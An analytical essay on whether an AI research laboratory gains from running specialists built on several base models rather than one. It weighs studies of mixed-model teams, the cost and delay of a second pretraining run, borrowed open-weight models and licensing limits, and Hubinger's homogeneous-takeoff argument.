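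*RL Grokking Recipe* used synthetic problems designed to require strategies that the model had not learned. After reinforcement learning in stages, the model solved one family of these problems completely. This result is easier to interpret than one from a large and varied training set, which might already contain the supposedly new strategy. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can expand a model's reasoning capacity.

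The two sides may disagree less than their titles suggest. A base model that fails at a problem 256 times in a row could still have a true success rate of around 1 per cent. A base that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts would look incapable in such a test, but a training run with millions of attempts would include some successes and make them more common. Once a model has learned an easier skill, it can reach combinations that it would almost never have produced before. Longer or better-staged training could then build abilities well outside what anyone could sample from the base, even though those abilities developed from the base's own attempts.

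That would let siblings differ more, but the base would still influence what they learn. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) studies how the base determines which strategies reinforcement learning can later select and strengthen, using an artificial task in which the researchers also control the pretraining. A laboratory's sibling specialists may learn different strategies if they train for a long time on different problems, but they may learn the same ones if they train on the same problems, because they start from the same first attempts. The public results come from puzzles and from models much smaller than those at the frontier, so they don't show how much siblings would differ after months of training on real research.

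### What fine-tuning may leave in place

Skills, style and preferred approaches are the easiest to change, because the developer can demonstrate or reward them. A misconception is harder to correct. Suppose a base model attributes sudden failures in large training runs to bad data when the real cause is numerical precision. If a laboratory trains its specialists on short runs, where such failures never occur, the grader never penalises the mistake. The debugging and data-cleaning specialists will both keep it, however much they differ in other ways.

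If the laboratory includes long runs in the debugging specialist's training, the mistake lowers that specialist's reward and may disappear, while its sibling keeps it. The two siblings can then correct each other. So fine-tuning can reduce shared errors that a grader exposes. Errors that no grader exposes are more likely to survive in every sibling, and these are the ones a laboratory most needs its reviewers to catch.

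A laboratory can fill gaps in a model's knowledge by supplying the missing facts in training examples or documents, if it knows what is missing. Reinforcement learning is less useful for this, since it can't reward a fact that never appears in any of the model's attempts. Distillation can add approaches that the base lacks. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions performed well above its base, however many attempts both had.

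A single-base laboratory could widen its specialists' range in this way, but the new approaches came from a stronger model with its own pretraining. A laboratory at the frontier may not find a teacher stronger overall than its own model. It could still look for one that is better in a particular field and train only one group of siblings on that teacher's solutions.

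## Whether mixed teams outperform teams built on the best model

A mixed team can have less correlated errors than a team of copies and still do worse if the added models are weaker. A fair test compares a mixed team with an equally large team of copies of the laboratory's best model. Many experiments use a baseline that is easier to beat, such as a single answer or an average model, which explains much of the apparent disagreement among their results.

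### Two varied agents against sixteen identical ones

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) claim in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* that two diverse agents can match or beat sixteen identical ones. They tested three small open models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) on seven question sets covering subjects such as arithmetic, science, medicine and formal logic. The agents either voted once or debated for four rounds. Some teams also had personas, assigned by prompt lines such as "You are a careful logician". The table gives the results for voting.

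| Team | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Accuracy with that many | Best accuracy at any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same prompt | 16 | 65.3% | 65.5% |
| Same model, different personas | 8 | 65.4% | 66.0% |
| Different models, same prompt | 4 | 67.3% | 71.5% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 67.7% | 76.9% |

The scores in the first two rows are averages over three teams, one for each model, so they estimate how a laboratory would do if it picked its model at random rather than using the best one. If the three models scored 80, 65 and 50 per cent, a mixed team with 68 per cent would beat their average of 65 but score 12 points below a team of copies of the best model.

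Yang and colleagues give exact scores for each model on only one of the seven sets, formal logic. In the table below, the single-model columns show results for whichever model did best at each team size, again with voting.

| Agents | Best single model, no personas | Mixed, no personas | Best single model, personas | Mixed, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.2% | 48.4% |
| 4 | 42.9% | 47.6% | 54.0% | 52.4% |
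| 8 | 43.7% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 55.6% |
| 12 | 44.4% | 48.4% | 54.0% | 57.9% |
| 16 | 44.4% | 50.0% | 54.8% | 54.0% |

Without personas, mixed teams of four or more agents scored 4 to 6 points higher than teams built on the best model. With personas, mixed teams were ahead at three team sizes and behind at two. The percentages imply a test of 126 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 4.5 points, and no single gap is strong evidence of a difference. A mixed team of two agents with personas scored higher than sixteen copies of the best model without personas, but four copies of one model with personas scored higher than both.

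The study itself reports a much larger lead over the best single model, of up to 14 points. That figure comes from teams that debated, and debate badly hurt some of the single-model teams. Eight copies of Llama with personas scored 52.4 per cent when they voted and 35.7 per cent after debating. The mixed team of eight scored 53.2 per cent after debating, only one question better than the Llama copies that voted. Mixing models therefore seems to have protected the team from the harm done by debate, which a laboratory could also avoid by not using debate.

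Personas may also do more than add variety. In a vote on the same test, two copies of GPT-5-mini without personas scored 0 per cent, below the roughly 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. With personas they scored 36 per cent. The plain prompt must have caused some failure other than a lack of variety, perhaps in how the model wrote its answers, which the personas happened to fix.

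Yang and colleagues explain their results by the number of "effective channels" in a team, an idea close to the effective number but measured from the text of the answers. They turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and build a table of how similar the answers are. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of that table, scaled to add up to 1, the measure is

K\* = 2ᴴ, where H = −Σ λᵢ log₂ λᵢ

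K\* measures how varied a team's answers are, from 1 if they are all alike to the number of agents if they have nothing in common. On a set of science questions, telling agents to be different people raised K\* from 1.20 to 1.35 but raised the team's accuracy by only 0.2 points. Building the agents on different models raised K\* to only 1.25 but raised accuracy by 2.5 points.

### Sampling the best model again

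Much of the interest in mixing language models goes back to *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). In this method, several models each answer a question, and the models in the next layer read all those answers before writing their own. The method was tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 judge compares a system's responses to everyday requests with reference answers. A team of open models scored 65.1 per cent, compared with 57.5 per cent for GPT-4o.

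*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the gains from combining models' answers come from the variety of models. Six open models each wrote one answer, and Qwen1.5-110B combined them. On their own, the six models averaged 37.3 per cent, and the best of them, WizardLM-2-8x22B, scored 53.1 per cent with a single answer. The mixed team scored 59.1 per cent, but the score rose to 65.7 per cent when Qwen combined six samples from WizardLM instead.

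Wang and colleagues had tried a similar single-writer team and found that it did worse than mixing models. Li and colleagues suspect that the earlier experiment used a weaker writer, because the 2024 paper does not name the writer.

But the winning team also used models from two developers, with WizardLM writing the answers and Qwen combining them. The experiment shows that adding weak writers does harm, though it doesn't rule out a gain from a second model. In a later test, Li and colleagues used one model for both jobs. Two fine-tunes of Google's Gemma 2 gained 1.8 and 2.6 points over their single answers, but the test included no mixed team for comparison.

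The researchers then tried 13 mixtures of six writers on three tests, drawing the writers from a general model, a coding model and a mathematics model.

| Team | General knowledge | Reading code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer from the best model for the test | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Best of the 13 mixtures | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Six answers from the best model, which also combines them | 69.0% | 52.6% | 69.8% |

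On code and mathematics, even the best mixture did worse than a single answer from the right specialist. The last row uses a different model in each column, so the result favours giving each job to the model that does it best, rather than owning only one model. If those models come from different bases, the workforce has several bases even if no team within it is mixed.

Mixing did slightly better when the system couldn't identify the type of question. Li and colleagues averaged scores across the three tests and compared the mixtures with six copies of the best all-round model. Two of the 13 mixtures scored higher, by 0.35 and 0.17 points. Picking the right specialist for each test would have added about 3 points, even with the same general model combining the answers.

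To separate quality from variety, the researchers scored more than 70 teams on each test. They fitted

team score = α × quality + β × diversity + constant

where quality is the writers' average accuracy and diversity is the effective number of different answers they give. Both are in standard deviations, so that α and β are comparable. Quality had the larger effect on all three tests. It was worth 2.6 points per standard deviation on general knowledge, 4.5 on code and 4.7 on mathematics, compared with 1.8, 1.4 and 2.8 for diversity. Diversity did help, then, but less than the accuracy a team usually gives up to get it.

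Two further tests used models of nearly equal strength. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B each got about 66 per cent on general knowledge. With Qwen combining the answers, three answers from each model gave 70.7 per cent, six from Qwen gave 69.0 and six from Llama gave 71.3. The other test added a second model to a system that already combined 30 answers from Qwen. Adding Llama raised accuracy by about 2 per cent. Adding the coding model, which was about 5 per cent less accurate than Qwen on this test, lowered it by more than 1.5. A thirty-first answer from Qwen would presumably not have helped, so the gain in this case came from adding a different base model of equal strength.

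### Choosing three models out of eleven

A laboratory choosing among several models could look for ones that are both strong and different. Teng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Which Models Work Well Together?* with eleven open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and seven multiple-choice exams. They profiled the models on one set of questions and tested teams of three on another. Their method ranks teams by average accuracy, with small bonuses if the members fail on different questions and if they assign different probabilities to the answer options.

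| Team | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best model sampled three times, majority vote | 71.94% |
| Three random models | 71.94% |
| Three most accurate models | 74.72% |
| Three models chosen for accuracy and difference | 75.52% |

The last three rows use stacking, in which a simple program learns from the profiling questions how much weight to give each model. The study's main result is the 0.80-point gap between the last two rows, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.44 to 1.16. The whole gap comes from three exams, because both methods picked the same team on the other four. On six further exams, the gap was 0.31 points.

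The larger gap, of 2.8 points, matters more for a laboratory choosing between one base model and several. It is the lead that the three most accurate models, which are already a mixed team, had over three samples of the best one. The mixed team was ahead on all seven exams. Learned weights don't explain this, because simply averaging the three models' probabilities gave 74.79 per cent.

This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, but the conditions were different. Their six general models scored between 25 and 53 per cent, and most were far below the best. Here, the top three came from a pool of eleven similar-sized models, so their scores were probably much closer together. The exam format may also have favoured mixing. Team members answered with a single letter and no written reasoning, which gives copies of the same model little chance to diverge. On long tasks, copies can take different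 routes, so sampling the best model again should help more.

The strongest models also tended to resemble each other, as in the leaderboard comparisons described earlier. When the method changed a team, it replaced a strong but redundant member with a more unusual one. Teng and colleagues worked out when such a swap must pay off:

gain in accuracy ≥ (1 − θ)(D_Q − D_S) + (J_S − J_Q)/d − θ(q_Q − q_S) − ε

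Q is the team of the most accurate models, and S is the team chosen for both accuracy and difference. D is the average chance that both members of a pair are wrong, J is how far apart a pair's answer probabilities are, and q is the members' average accuracy. The constants θ (between 0 and 1) and d depend on how confident the models are, and ε corrects for variety that Q already has. If the right-hand side is positive, S is certain to do better than Q. Fewer shared failures and more disagreement in S increase the right-hand side, and lower accuracy reduces it.

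The proof assumes, generously, that a mistaken model still ranks the right answer second. One correct member can then overrule two that share a mistake, and the team fails only if all three rank the same wrong answer first. Research misconceptions are often more severe. A model that confidently attributes training failures to bad data may give the true cause almost no probability.

### How much weaker the second model can be

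For pooled estimates, a short calculation gives the point at which a weaker partner stops helping. Suppose that two groups of AI researchers each forecast how much a proposed change will improve the next model, and that neither group is biased. The best group's forecast has a standard error of 1, the second group's has a standard error of v, and the two errors have correlation r. If the laboratory gives the groups equal weight, the variance of the average is

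(1 + v² + 2rv) / 4

The best group alone has a variance of 1, so mixing helps only if

v² + 2rv < 3

which is the same as v < √(r² + 3) − r. At r = 0.77, the correlation found between commercial models' forecasts, the limit is 1.13. The second group's standard error can be at most 13 per cent larger than the first's. At r = 0.4, it can be 38 per cent larger.

Equal weights are a poor choice if one group is known to be better. The ideal weight for the second group is

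(1 − rv) / (1 + v² − 2rv)

and this is positive whenever r is below 1/v. At r = 0.77, a second group can then be of some use until its standard error is 30 per cent larger, and at r = 0.4 until it is two and a half times as large. The table shows how much use it is.

| Correlation | Second group's standard error | Variance with equal weights | Variance with ideal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
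| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.07 | 0.99 |
| 0.77 | 1.5 | 1.39 | 1.00 (weight of zero) |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.11 | 0.92 |

Even with perfect weights, adding a second group that is 20 per cent less precise reduces the variance by 1 per cent at the higher correlation, compared with 18 per cent at the lower one. The laboratory also has to estimate the weights from past forecasts whose outcomes it knows. Teng and colleagues had about a thousand marked questions per exam for this, but a laboratory has far fewer large training runs to learn from.

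These limits are too high for large groups, because the 0.77 is a correlation between single models' forecasts. Averaging many copies removes their random noise but not their shared errors, so the averages of two groups correlate more strongly than single members do. If w and b are again the error correlations within and between bases, and both groups are large and equally noisy, the correlation between the averages is b/w. With w = 0.9 and b = 0.77, this correlation is 0.86, and the second group's standard error can be only about 8 per cent larger than the first's before equal weighting does harm. With b = 0.4, it can be about 34 per cent larger.

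### Mixed teams and research proposals

Early in a research project, a team needs a good range of ideas rather than the single right answer that exams and forecasts test for. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied this stage using more than 10,000 machine-generated research proposals on 20 topics in machine learning. In a typical session, three agents discussed a topic and wrote one proposal. The researchers ran 50 sessions per topic and measured the variety of the proposals with the Vendi Score, which is roughly the number of clearly distinct ideas in a set. Five experts who compared sets of proposals agreed with this measure 87 per cent of the time.

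Going from three agents per session to seven raised the average score only from 3.09 to 3.32. Most of these teams were copies of DeepSeek-V3, but Chen and colleagues also tested three-agent teams with one agent each from DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The table compares that test with single-model results from elsewhere in the study, and each result is based on 20 topics.

| Three agents per session | Vendi Score |
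|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 copies, as first-year PhD students | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.1 copies, as first-year PhD students | 2.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, as first-year PhD students | 3.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 copies, as senior researchers | 3.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3 copies, as senior researchers, more random sampling | 3.45 |

With the same roles, the mixed team produced about 23 per cent more variety than copies of DeepSeek and was ahead on 19 of the 20 topics. But copies of DeepSeek given a different role and more random sampling produced just as much variety as the mixed team. Changing prompts and settings could apparently add as much variety as using two additional models, which fits the effect of varied starting directions in Anthropic's experiment.

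A smaller test, on five topics, had different results. Mixing models raised variety by 34 per cent in teams of senior researchers from different fields. It raised variety by 15 per cent in teams with a leader and lowered it by 4 per cent in teams of PhD students, but neither change was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues infer that mixing helps mainly where authority would otherwise lead the agents to agree early. But this test compared 25 mixed proposals per topic with 50 single-model ones, and the single-model scores also came from a wider set of topics. A larger pool usually contains more distinct ideas, so the comparison was biased against mixing. The 20-topic test provides better evidence on the PhD-student teams, and it contradicts Chen and colleagues' inference.

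Even that test leaves the source of the variety unclear. The study didn't test teams made up only of GPT-4o or only of Claude, and either might be more varied than DeepSeek teams. Each model also held the same position in every discussion. The baseline scores for plain DeepSeek teams are inconsistent too, since the mixed team's reported lead over them implies a score of 1.66, but the study's other experiments give 3.09.

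More variety is also useful only if the extra ideas are good. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 grade proposals from five kinds of single-model team. The kind with the most varied proposals scored 7.9 out of 10 for overall quality, compared with 8.5 for the kind with the least varied, but it scored higher for feasibility, at 8.0 against 6.4. The researchers report no grades for the mixed-model teams, and nobody carried out the proposed experiments.

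### When one success is enough

A weaker model does less harm in a search than in a vote, because a search needs only one success. Every wrong answer in a vote counts against the right one, but a wrong attempt in a search only takes time and computing power to test. Li and colleagues note that sampling a model many times works well in mathematics and programming, where software can check each attempt, but that other tasks need some way to choose among the answers. A laboratory can sometimes check a research idea too, by running an experiment.

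Suppose model A is stronger than model B. On 60 per cent of research problems, each attempt by A has a 50 per cent chance of success and each attempt by B has a 20 per cent chance. On the other 40 per cent, A never succeeds and each attempt by B has a 5 per cent chance. On a single attempt at a random problem, A therefore has a 30 per cent chance of success and B has a 14 per cent chance.

Suppose the laboratory now runs 20 experiments per problem, each testing one attempt. If all 20 attempts come from A, the laboratory solves nearly all of the first group of problems and none of the second, or 60 per cent of all problems. If 10 come from each model, it still solves nearly all of the first group. B's 10 attempts also give it a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40 per cent chance of solving each problem in the second group, which raises the total to 76 per cent.

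The same mixture would do badly in a vote. On the first group of problems, it would lower the right answer's share of the votes from 50 to 35 per cent. On the second, the right answer would get 2.5 per cent of the votes and almost certainly lose. The laboratory gains from B only if it tests the minority's ideas instead of putting them to a vote.

After ten failed attempts by A, the problem is almost certainly from the second group. Another attempt by A then has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of success, while an attempt by B has about 5 per cent, which is why B is useful here. This is Hong and Page's argument in terms of probabilities. B's success rate on the problems that A has failed to solve, which exam averages don't measure, matters much more than its average ability.

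B's advantage also depends on how many experiments the laboratory can run on each problem. With these numbers, A is the better choice for the first four attempts at each problem, and B is better from the fifth. If each experiment is a large training run and the budget covers only three or four per problem, the laboratory should use only A.

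## What a second base model costs

A second base model needs its own final training run, the one that produces the finished model. The added cost to a laboratory depends mostly on how much of its preparation for the first run it can reuse for the second.

### The final run and the work before it

For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI companies' computing, assumes a final run on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, lasting 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric middle of each range gives

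63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

If all the low values are right, the run cost about $130 million, and if all the high ones are, about $1.2 billion.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs of all OpenAI's released models took 9.6 per cent of the roughly $5 billion the company spent on computing for research and development in 2024. The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models OpenAI never released. The share was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that published their spending when they listed on the stock market. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model.

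Spending has grown a lot since then. Tom's Hardware's analysis of Anthropic's IPO filing (*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*) implies that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If final training runs took a tenth of that, they cost about $600 million in six months.

Let F be the share of research computing that goes on final runs, E the share that goes on everything else, and s the fraction of that other work that the laboratory must repeat for a second base. Then

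extra cost = F + sE

| Preparatory work repeated | Extra cost if F is 9.6% (OpenAI) | Extra cost if F is 22.6% (MiniMax) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 22.6% |
| A quarter | 32.2% | 42.0% |
| Half | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

The top row describes a second run of the same recipe from new starting weights. This is cheap, but a different recipe would probably remove more of the shared failures, as Eckhardt and Lee's model implies. A different recipe needs its own tuning experiments. A frontier laboratory has probably tested several recipes before choosing one, so its second choice may need less new work than an untried recipe.

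Denain and Wu measured spending. Final runs use more of the chips' capacity than experiments do, so the final run's share of computation is probably higher than its share of spending.

### Data, staff, post-training and serving

Both base models can train on the same data at no extra cost, but they can then learn the same false beliefs from it. Training them on different data requires money to buy more data or computing power to generate it.

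Staff costs are harder to separate out. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that computing and infrastructure took $7.33 billion of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, which leaves at most $5.32 billion for staff. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* says the company had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. If a second base model needed a dedicated team of 100 people, each costing $2 million a year, the team would add $200 million a year, about half the estimated cost of GPT-4.5's final training run. In a laboratory that had automated its research, AI researchers would do much of this work, using computing power taken from other projects.

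The second base also needs its own post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn it into a useful researcher. The estimates above count post-training as part of the final run. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that post-training took between 1 and 30 per cent as much computing power as training the base model. The laboratory can reuse its problems, graders and written examples, but each model has to make its own attempts during reinforcement learning. Ten specialisms on two bases require twenty fine-tunes. Training the second base on the first one's solutions would be cheaper, but would also pass on the first one's mistakes.

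Running two base models costs little more than running one if a large group of researchers runs on each. A laboratory with 5,000 researchers on each base can keep the servers for both fully used. A small group is less efficient, because three reviewers need as much memory for the model's weights as a hundred would. Engineers also have to make each model run efficiently. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5, through lower prices and better efficiency. A laboratory that did this engineering only for its main base would pay more to run the second.

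### How far a split budget sets a model back

One way to measure how much a divided budget weakens each model is to ask how long ago a single-base laboratory could have trained an equally good model. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, and the laboratory divides its training budget equally among k bases, then

months behind = 12 × ln k / ln g

If computing power grows fivefold a year and better algorithms contribute another factor of three, then g is 15, and halving the budget sets each model back by 12 × 0.693 / 2.708, or about three months.

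| Yearly growth | Two bases | Four bases |
|---|---|---|
| Computing 5×, algorithms 3× | 3.1 months | 6.1 months |
| Computing 5×, algorithms unchanged | 5.2 months | 10.3 months |
| Computing 3×, algorithms 3× | 3.8 months | 7.6 months |
| Computing 2×, algorithms 2× | 6.0 months | 12.0 months |

Company accounts are only a loose check on these growth rates. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development grew more slowly, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. But it also reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing of all kinds in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Computing power grows faster than spending when chips become better value, but a laboratory need not put the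 increase into its final training runs. Epoch AI estimates, for example, that GPT-5's final run used less computing power than GPT-4.5's.

The threefold rate for algorithms is less certain because researchers have to infer it from how much computing power different models needed to reach the same performance. Three months is therefore a reasonable central guess for the delay from having two base models, but five or six months would not be surprising.

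The delay stays the same from year to year as long as growth is steady. It can't be converted directly into the limits worked out earlier for a weaker team member, because nobody has shown how much less accurate a model's research forecasts become when it is three months behind.

A laboratory may be able to train a second base model without halving its final run. If that run takes 10 per cent of research computing, the laboratory can make room for another of the same size by cutting its other research computing from 90 per cent of the total to 80, a reduction of about 11 per cent. If this slows algorithmic progress by 11 per cent and the second run needs no new experiments, the laboratory's algorithms improve 2.7-fold in a year instead of threefold, which puts it about two weeks behind. The delay grows by two weeks each year, so it would take almost six years to match the three months lost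 by halving the run. If the final run took 22.6 per cent of research computing, as at MiniMax, the delay would grow by about six weeks a year.

However, training two full-sized base models at once requires two large clusters of chips. With only one cluster, the laboratory would have to train them one after the other. If each run took the time that Epoch AI assumes for GPT-4.5, the second base would arrive three to five and a half months after the first.

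### Dividing the data

A laboratory could also make its models differ by training each on a different part of the data. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested this approach with models trained repeatedly on model-written text. This matters to an automated laboratory because its researchers may generate much of their successors' training data.

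Hodel and West used two small language models, GPT2 and OPT-125m. They made groups of 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of each model, divided a collection of Wikipedia text equally among the copies in a group and fine-tuned each copy on its share. Every copy then wrote continuations of passages from its share. They pooled and shuffled this output, divided it among the copies again and repeated the process for ten rounds. Every group had the same total data and computing power. They measured perplexity on real text that the models had not trained on. Perplexity is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the words that follow.

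In the first round, the single model trained on all the real text and scored best, while each of the sixteen copies trained on only a sixteenth of it and did much worse. The single model then got worse quickly as it trained on its own output, a process known as model collapse. Groups of several copies retained more of what the real text contained, and the group of sixteen improved over time. Averaged over all ten rounds, the group of four copies did best for both kinds of model.

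The first version of the paper concluded that diversity helps only up to an optimal level. In a later version, Hodel and West found that the best number of copies rises with the number of rounds. A single model had the best average over the first three rounds for OPT-125m and the first two for GPT2. For OPT-125m, the best number was still rising after ten rounds. With a larger model of 350 million parameters, the best number over ten rounds rose from 4 to 16, the most they tried. Replacing 10 per cent of the generated text with real text helped the single model most, but neither this nor more random sampling changed the best number of copies much.

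The explanation changed as well. The first version described a trade-off between the variety that a group can express and how well each member learns. The later version proposes that new data help a model only if they are closer to real text than the model already is:

value of the data = model's distance from real text − data's distance from real text

A model's own output is about as far from real text as the model itself, so the model has little to learn from it and may get worse by training on it. Text from another copy may preserve things the first copy has lost. Hodel and West present this as a hypothesis that fits their results.

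All the copies in the main experiments came from one pretrained model, so the results support using different fine-tunes of one base at least as much as using separate bases. The scores are also averages for individual models and don't measure how well a group works together. A laboratory would filter the text that its models write, which could slow the collapse. It could also train both bases on all its data, since training one model doesn't use up the data. In further experiments, Hodel and West found that the single model's early advantage can disappear when a group combines different kinds of model, or gets additional data instead of a share of the same data.

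### Smaller, forked and older models

A second base model can be weaker than the first and still be useful, particularly in a search where one success is enough. The table shows several ways of dividing a fixed training budget, again assuming that effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Each delay is relative to one model trained with the whole budget.

| Use of the budget | Main base | Second base |
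|---|---|---|
| Equal halves | 3.1 months behind | 3.1 months behind |
| Three quarters and one quarter | 1.3 months | 6.1 months |
| Nine tenths and one tenth | 0.5 months | 10.2 months |
| Fork after 10% of pretraining | 2.8 months | 2.8 months |
| Fork after 50% of pretraining | 1.8 months | 1.8 months |
| Fork after 90% of pretraining | 0.4 months | 0.4 months |

Training a small second base model barely delays the main one. Developers already train small models to sell, and going by the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, GPT-4o mini took about a seventh as much computing power as GPT-4o. A small base can be fully independent if it has its own data and training recipe, but it will be weak. The obvious way to strengthen it is to train it on the large model's answers, which makes it less independent.

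With a fork, the two bases share the early training. If they fork after a fraction f of the training, two full-length models take the compute of 2 − f full runs, or 1.5 runs for a fork at the halfway point. The latest forks need the least compute, but if the image experiments described earlier are a guide, they may be little more useful than ordinary fine-tunes.

Keeping an older base model requires no new pretraining. At 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute, a six-month-old base would have about a quarter as much as a new one, making it about as weak as a new base trained on a quarter of the budget. The laboratory can narrow the gap by fine-tuning the old base with its newest methods. However, a developer will usually have reused much of the old base's data and code for the new one, and may have trained the new one on text the old one generated.

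Newer base models also aren't always larger. GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, so an older base can contain knowledge that its successor never learned.

### Borrowed models

A laboratory can avoid the whole cost of pretraining a second base model by using an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The laboratory can fine-tune the model and run it on its own servers. Open-weight models from other companies should also be more independent of the laboratory's first model than a second one it trained itself, because those companies have different staff and often use different methods.

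Their developers usually have much less computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in one year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. By the formula above, a model with a tenth of the computing power and equally good algorithms would be about ten months behind. The real lag can be shorter. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute.

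A lab can catch up by learning from the leaders' models, but a model borrowed from that lab is then less independent of theirs. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. They also mention a test in which Z.ai's GLM-5 often identified itself as Claude, but give it little weight because the model could have picked this up from text on the web. A MiniMax model might therefore be a worse second base for Anthropic than its separate pretraining suggests, and OpenAI might gain more from it.

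Renting a rival's best model avoids the lag, but it is expensive at scale. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.29 billion, and serving its paying customers cost $2.38 billion, so a laboratory paying average prices would pay almost seven times what the model costs Anthropic to run. Renting could still be far cheaper than a training run for a few reviewers, but probably not for thousands of full-time researchers.

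Contracts are the larger obstacle. Anthropic's commercial terms, as ConductAtlas records them, forbid customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic expressly approves. A rival that used Claude to develop its next model would seem to need that approval. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* recounts that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained its models on OpenAI's output. OpenAI regards this as a breach of its terms.

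That history led to a dispute over Cursor, a coding tool that offered models from several developers. In August 2026, Musk's company SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November and supply no new ones before then. Cursor's contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership, and 76 days was the longest notice the contract allowed.

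The cutoff never happened, because OpenAI extended access on 12 November and announced a new agreement on 2 December, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, would get the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement strengthens the protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, but neither company disclosed the financial terms. The deal lets Grok Build's customers use OpenAI's models, but it doesn't establish that SpaceX may use them to develop its own model, Grok. A laboratory would need that kind of permission to put rented models in its research workforce.

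## How takeoff speed and competition favour a single base

Training a second base model takes time as well as money, and a laboratory may have very little time to spare once AI systems do its research. Takeoff is the period when AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that people discussing takeoff paid a lot of attention to its speed and too little to how similar the AI systems in it would be. He expected a homogeneous takeoff, in which most systems are copies of each other or closely related. He was mainly concerned with what this would mean for safety, but his five reasons for expecting it also bear on how many base models a laboratory would train.

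### Hubinger's five reasons

Training an advanced system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Anyone who has trained such a system can therefore afford to run many copies, and Hubinger expected developers to fine-tune the system they had instead of training a new one for each use. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give a sense of how many copies this could mean. They estimate that OpenAI's hardware can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that an AI agent uses about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's eight-hour day of work. That gives

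10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

or a workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's.

However, training one additional base would add relatively little to the computation used by a workforce that large. As a rule of thumb, training on a token takes three times as much computation as generating one. If a model trains on 50 trillion tokens, its pretraining takes as much computation as generating 150 trillion, which is 15 days of output at OpenAI's estimated rate. Hubinger was comparing copies with a separate training run for every application. Copying saves a lot of computation over that alternative, but much less over a single second run.

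Hubinger also expected most organisations to buy or license the first advanced system, because training a competitor would cost too much. Ordinary AI customers mostly do this, but the leading developers have kept training their own models. Epoch AI projects that by 2030 there will be tens to hundreds of models that each took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, although many will be well behind the frontier.

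Some organisations would compete anyway, such as a state that didn't want to depend on another country's AI. Hubinger thought they would copy a design that had already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. A participant in the discussion that followed compared this to fighter aircraft. In the First World War almost all of them were biplanes with cloth-covered frames, and in the Second they were metal monoplanes, whichever country built them. The high error correlations between different companies' models are consistent with this kind of convergence. Developers also pursue the same skills. Google, for example, has set up a team to catch up with Anthropic in coding, according to The Decoder. But a company may develop the same skill by another method, and a secret training recipe is harder to copy than an aircraft.

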